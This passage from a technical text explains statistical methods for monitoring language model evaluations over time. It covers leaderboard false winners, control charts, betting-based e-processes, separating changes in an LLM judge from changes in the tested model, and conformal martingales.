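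For profiles, Allouah and Duchi propose the Frontier Ladder, which publishes a profile, with added noise, only if it clearly improves on the earlier ones under some weighting. Requiring a clear margin helps even without noise. On HELM Capabilities, requiring an improvement of more than half a percentage point reduced false winners to 67% with profile feedback and 8% with overall scores. Larger margins reduce false winners further but also hide real improvements.

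Fresh items give a stronger guarantee if the developer chooses the version before anyone draws the items. In one test by Dubey and Huo, an operator replaced a model with a weaker one. The system returned a set of possible answers, which was meant to omit the correct one at most 10% of the time. The miss rate was 8.9% with fresh calibration data for the new model and 15.4% with the old model's calibration.

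New items may be easier or harder than the old ones, so both model versions have to answer them. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) recommends freezing each edition of a growing benchmark, restarting the test for each edition and dividing the error budget among the editions. Each result then applies only to its own edition. A customer can prepare for silent updates by collecting the current version's answers to a reserve of private items.

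### Control charts

Factories have long monitored production with control charts, which plot a statistic for each new observation and raise an alarm when it crosses a limit. The run length is the number of points up to the alarm, and the average run length (ARL) is its expected value. *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (2025) explains that if the points are independent and each has a false-alarm probability of α, the ARL without a shift is 1/α. For α = 0.5%, this is 200.

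A chart with an ARL of 200 has about a 63% chance of raising a false alarm within the first 200 points, and any chart that runs forever will eventually raise one. False alarms would come about every four years with weekly profiles and about every eight days with hourly ones.

A T² chart plots the squared distance of each new profile from the baseline mean, scaled by the covariance matrix. If the mean and covariance are known and the profiles are normally distributed, the control limit comes from the chi-squared distribution. Each point uses only one profile, so the chart detects large shifts quickly but small ones slowly. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) detects small shifts faster because it combines each new profile with the earlier ones. The table gives average run lengths (ARLs) for two benchmarks, with shifts measured in standard deviations (as a Mahalanobis distance).

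| Chart | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T² on single profiles | 200 | 42 | 6.9 |
| EWMA of profiles, weight 0.1 on the newest | 200 | 10 | 4.4 |

Changliang Zou and Fugee Tsung introduced a chart based on multivariate signs in 2011. Dovoedo and Chakraborti, in *Effect of Phase I Sample Size*, describe how it works:

1. The evaluator uses baseline profiles to estimate a multivariate median and Tyler's robust covariance matrix.
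2. For each new profile, the evaluator subtracts the median, standardises the result with the matrix and keeps only its direction, the spatial sign *U*ₜ.
3. The chart averages the directions as *w*ₜ = λ*U*ₜ + (1 − λ)*w*ₜ₋₁, starting from zero.
4. It raises an alarm when [(2 − λ)*p*/λ] × ‖*w*ₜ‖² exceeds a limit, where *p* is the number of benchmarks.

The control limit is the same for every elliptical distribution and for some skewed ones if the median and matrix are known, but the evaluator has to estimate them. In simulations by Dovoedo and Chakraborti with a small baseline sample, the average run length without a shift fell from the intended 200 to 107 for two normal scores and 91 for three, so false alarms were about twice as frequent as planned. Estimating the baseline also degrades T² charts.

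A higher limit restores the ARL but makes the chart slower to detect shifts. For one small shift, the average delay was 94 observations with a small baseline sample, compared with 66 if the median and matrix were known. For a larger shift, the delays were 10.1 and 9.0. Other charts are exactly distribution-free. *Phase I Distribution-Free Control Charts for Individual Observations Using Runs and Patterns* (2025) presents charts that check whether past observations were stable and keep their stated false-alarm probability even when heavy tails make ordinary charts unreliable.

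Xie recommends treating the monitoring of deployed language models as this kind of process control. After an alarm, the operator may have to suspend the old calibration and rebuild it for the changed system.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

An e-process limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the evaluator checks. It works like a gambler who bets that the null hypothesis is wrong. Flips between two versions, which behave like fair coin tosses if the versions are equally accurate, are a simple example. The evaluator looks for an excess of losses as follows:

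1. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each flip, the gambler chooses a share λ of the wealth, between 0 and 1, using only earlier flips.
3. If the flip is a loss, the wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ. If it is a gain, the wealth is multiplied by 1 − λ.
4. The evaluator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% level.

If the null hypothesis is true, the expected factor is ½(1 + λ) + ½(1 − λ) = 1, so the game is fair. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20, and the chance of ever doing so is *P*. The expected wealth is then at least 20*P* but can't exceed the starting wealth of 1, so *P* is at most 1/20. Jean Ville proved this inequality in 1939 for fair and unfavourable games in general.

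In the earlier example of 120 losses and 90 gains, betting λ = 0.2 every time leaves the gambler with 1.2¹²⁰ × 0.8⁹⁰, or about 6, which is not enough for an alarm. Even the best constant bet, chosen with hindsight, would reach only 8.6. An ordinary one-sided sign test on the same flips gives a p-value of about 0.02. The betting test gives weaker evidence at any particular point because it allows the evaluator to stop at any time.

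In return, the evaluator can keep collecting data. If four in seven flips are still losses, a gambler who knows this and bets λ = 1/7 reaches 20 after about 300 flips on average. A one-sided sign test with a fixed sample size also needs about 300 flips for 80% power. In practice the gambler has to learn the right bet from the data, so reaching 20 takes more flips.

For other scores between 0 and 1, the factor becomes 1 + λ(*m* − *x*), where *x* is the new score and *m* the baseline mean. With several benchmarks, the evaluator can run one gambler on each and average their wealth. The average is still a fair game, even if the benchmarks are correlated. The baseline mean must be accurate. If it is only an estimate, the test will eventually detect the estimation error as if it were a small permanent shift.

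The same wealth can carry over from one version to the next. Dubey and Huo do not reset it when a component changes, and they bet only that misses exceed their certified limit. With a total error budget of 5%, their method raised an alarm in all 210 simulated runs with a harmful change and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change.

Betting can also reduce the amount of human grading needed. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) use a language model to predict which version answered each question correctly, then ask people to check questions one at a time, in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*. Their method decides whether accuracy improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance, and it limits the chance of a wrong decision no matter when the checking stops. In their tests, it needed fewer human labels than all the other methods.

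Neyman allocation, the usual way to choose questions, mostly skips those on which the judge is confident. This can work poorly for betting, because a rare surprise on such a question has so much weight that the gambler must keep every bet small in case one occurs. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, Neyman allocation required more human labels with a judge that was 99.9% accurate than with one that was 93.3% accurate.

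An evaluator who runs a separate e-process for each version still needs a correction for the number of versions. A form of LOND based on e-values controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between the tests, including dependence caused by a shared baseline.

### When the judge changes

Many evaluators use a language model to judge open-ended answers. If the judge changes, the scores can fall even though the tested model is the same. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates changes in the judge from changes in the tested model with anchor items, which are stored answers with human scores. The current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor at every fifth position in the stream of new answers. Since the stored answers and their human scores never change, only a change in the judge can shift the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores.

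Li converts the gap between judge and human to a number *g* between 0 and 1 and bets with factors 1 ± λ(*q* − *g*), where *q* is the original average. With five scoring criteria, two directions and a total error level of 10%, an alarm requires a wealth of 100. A second e-process tracks the scores of new answers. If the anchors trigger an alarm before the second process does, or within a set period after it, Li concludes that the judge changed. Otherwise, Li attributes an alarm to a change in the system.

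The experiments used two data sets with human scores, HelpSteer2 (replies from AI assistants) and TL;DR (summaries). Each stream had 1,200 positions, and any change came at position 300. Li compared the anchor process with two alternatives on the same anchor scores, using 60 streams per setting. One was a rolling z-test at the 5% level, repeated at every observation, which Li describes as standard industry practice. The other was Page-Hinkley, a classical change detector. Li calibrated its threshold on 60 separate unchanged streams. The table shows results for a real change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash.

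| Data and method | False alarms on unchanged streams | Changes detected | Median delay (positions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, e-process | 3% | 97% | 498 |
| HelpSteer2, rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 130 |
| HelpSteer2, Page-Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 555 |
| TL;DR, e-process | 3% | 83% | 555 |
| TL;DR, rolling z-test | 67% | 83% | 168 |
| TL;DR, Page-Hinkley | 3% | 40% | 550 |

The z-test is faster than the e-process, but it also raises an alarm in most unchanged streams, so its alarms are weak evidence of a change. In 16 of the 60 HelpSteer2 streams, it raised an alarm before the change. The e-process needed about 500 positions, or roughly 100 anchor scores, to detect this fairly small change. For a larger artificial change, it needed 120 positions on HelpSteer2 and 140 on TL;DR.

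Li never recorded the Gemini change as a decline in the system, partly because the new judge was more lenient and the second process tests only for falling scores. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test. With a waiting period of 300 positions, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 HelpSteer2 streams and in all 120 TL;DR streams. Half of these streams also contained a real decline in the system, which the method is designed not to report until the judge is recalibrated.

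The method needs enough anchors. With 50 anchors rescored at every twentieth position instead of 200 at every fifth, it wrongly attributed 48 of 60 artificial judge changes on HelpSteer2 to the system. The 200-anchor configuration did better but still missed 17 of 60 real declines in the system on that data set, and it cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every answer.

The error bound also assumes that an unchanged judge has the same average gap as before. Li used stored scores, so this was exactly true in the experiments. If a judge scores partly at random, the original average is uncertain, so an evaluator should score each anchor several times at the start.

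### Sequential ranks and conformal martingales

The rank-based counterpart of an e-process needs no baseline mean. After each run, the evaluator ranks the new score among all the scores so far. If the runs are exchangeable and the scores have no ties, the *n*-th score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to *n*, and its rank is independent of the earlier ranks. With ties, the evaluator uses the same random tie-breaking as in the rank test for API answers and computes

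*p*ₙ = (number of lower scores + *U* × number of equal scores)/*n*,

where *U* is again random between 0 and 1 and the score counts as equal to itself. These conformal p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, even for discrete scores.

A gambler can now bet that the p-values are not uniform. For example, multiplying the wealth by 1 + ε(½ − *p*ₙ) is a bet on low scores if ε is positive and on high scores if ε is negative. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) gives the general rule that the factor must never be negative and must average 1 over all values of *p* between 0 and 1. The wealth is then a conformal martingale, and Ville's inequality limits false alarms in the same way.

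Evaluators rarely know the direction of a change in advance. *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) describes the Simple Jumper, a method that divides the gambler's money between a bet on small p-values, a bet on large ones and no bet, and keeps moving part of it between the three. The gambler may use only the past p-values, not the scores. *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that this restriction makes useful fair bets possible. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) applied such martingales to deciding when a model needs retraining, and *WATCH* (2025) adapts them to monitor deployed AI systems.

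To use the method on whole profiles, the evaluator first reduces each profile to one number, such as its distance from the centre of all the profiles so far. The distance can account for correlations, as T² does. The p-values stay uniform as long as the formula treats all the profiles alike.

The main drawback is delay. With ε = 1, the wealth can grow by at most 50% per run, so it takes at least eight runs to get from 1 to 20, even if the new version fails completely. A long period without change makes this worse, because repeated betting in a fair game usually loses money. After 100 unchanged runs, the typical wealth is about 0.01, and reaching 20 then takes at least 19 runs. New runs also join the comparison group, so their scores gradually stop looking unusual. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows that the standard method can have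 long delays and develops a better method.

One way to avoid the losses from periods without a shift is to add a new gambler with a wealth of 1 before every run, and raise an alarm when the gamblers' combined wealth reaches 200. The average run length (ARL) without a shift is then at least 200 for any score distribution. As with other control charts, a false alarm will eventually occur.

### Where ranks have an advantage

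Bonferroni, Holm and LOND use only p-values, so they work equally well with T² and rank tests. Fresh items and limited feedback also help both kinds of test, because they change what the developer can learn from the benchmark. Rank tests have an advantage over T² mainly in continuous monitoring, when the baseline is uncertain or the scores are unbounded.

Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a fall in the cost of replies, and a single reply can cost up to 100 times the baseline average. A gambler who bets on the costs themselves must be able to survive such a reply, so their wealth can grow by at most about 1% per reply. Reaching a wealth of 20 then takes nearly 300 replies, even if the new version is free. A bet on the ranks could reach 20 in eight replies. Betting on a rise in cost is easier, because costs can't fall below zero, but it still requires a known baseline mean.

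This advantage depends on exchangeability. If the provider's servers slowly get faster, a conformal martingale on response times will eventually raise an alarm, even if the model hasn't changed. Dubey and Huo point out that such methods can also react to score changes that don't affect the number of errors. For right-or-wrong answers to the same items, ranks add nothing, because the bet on flips is already a sequential sign test.
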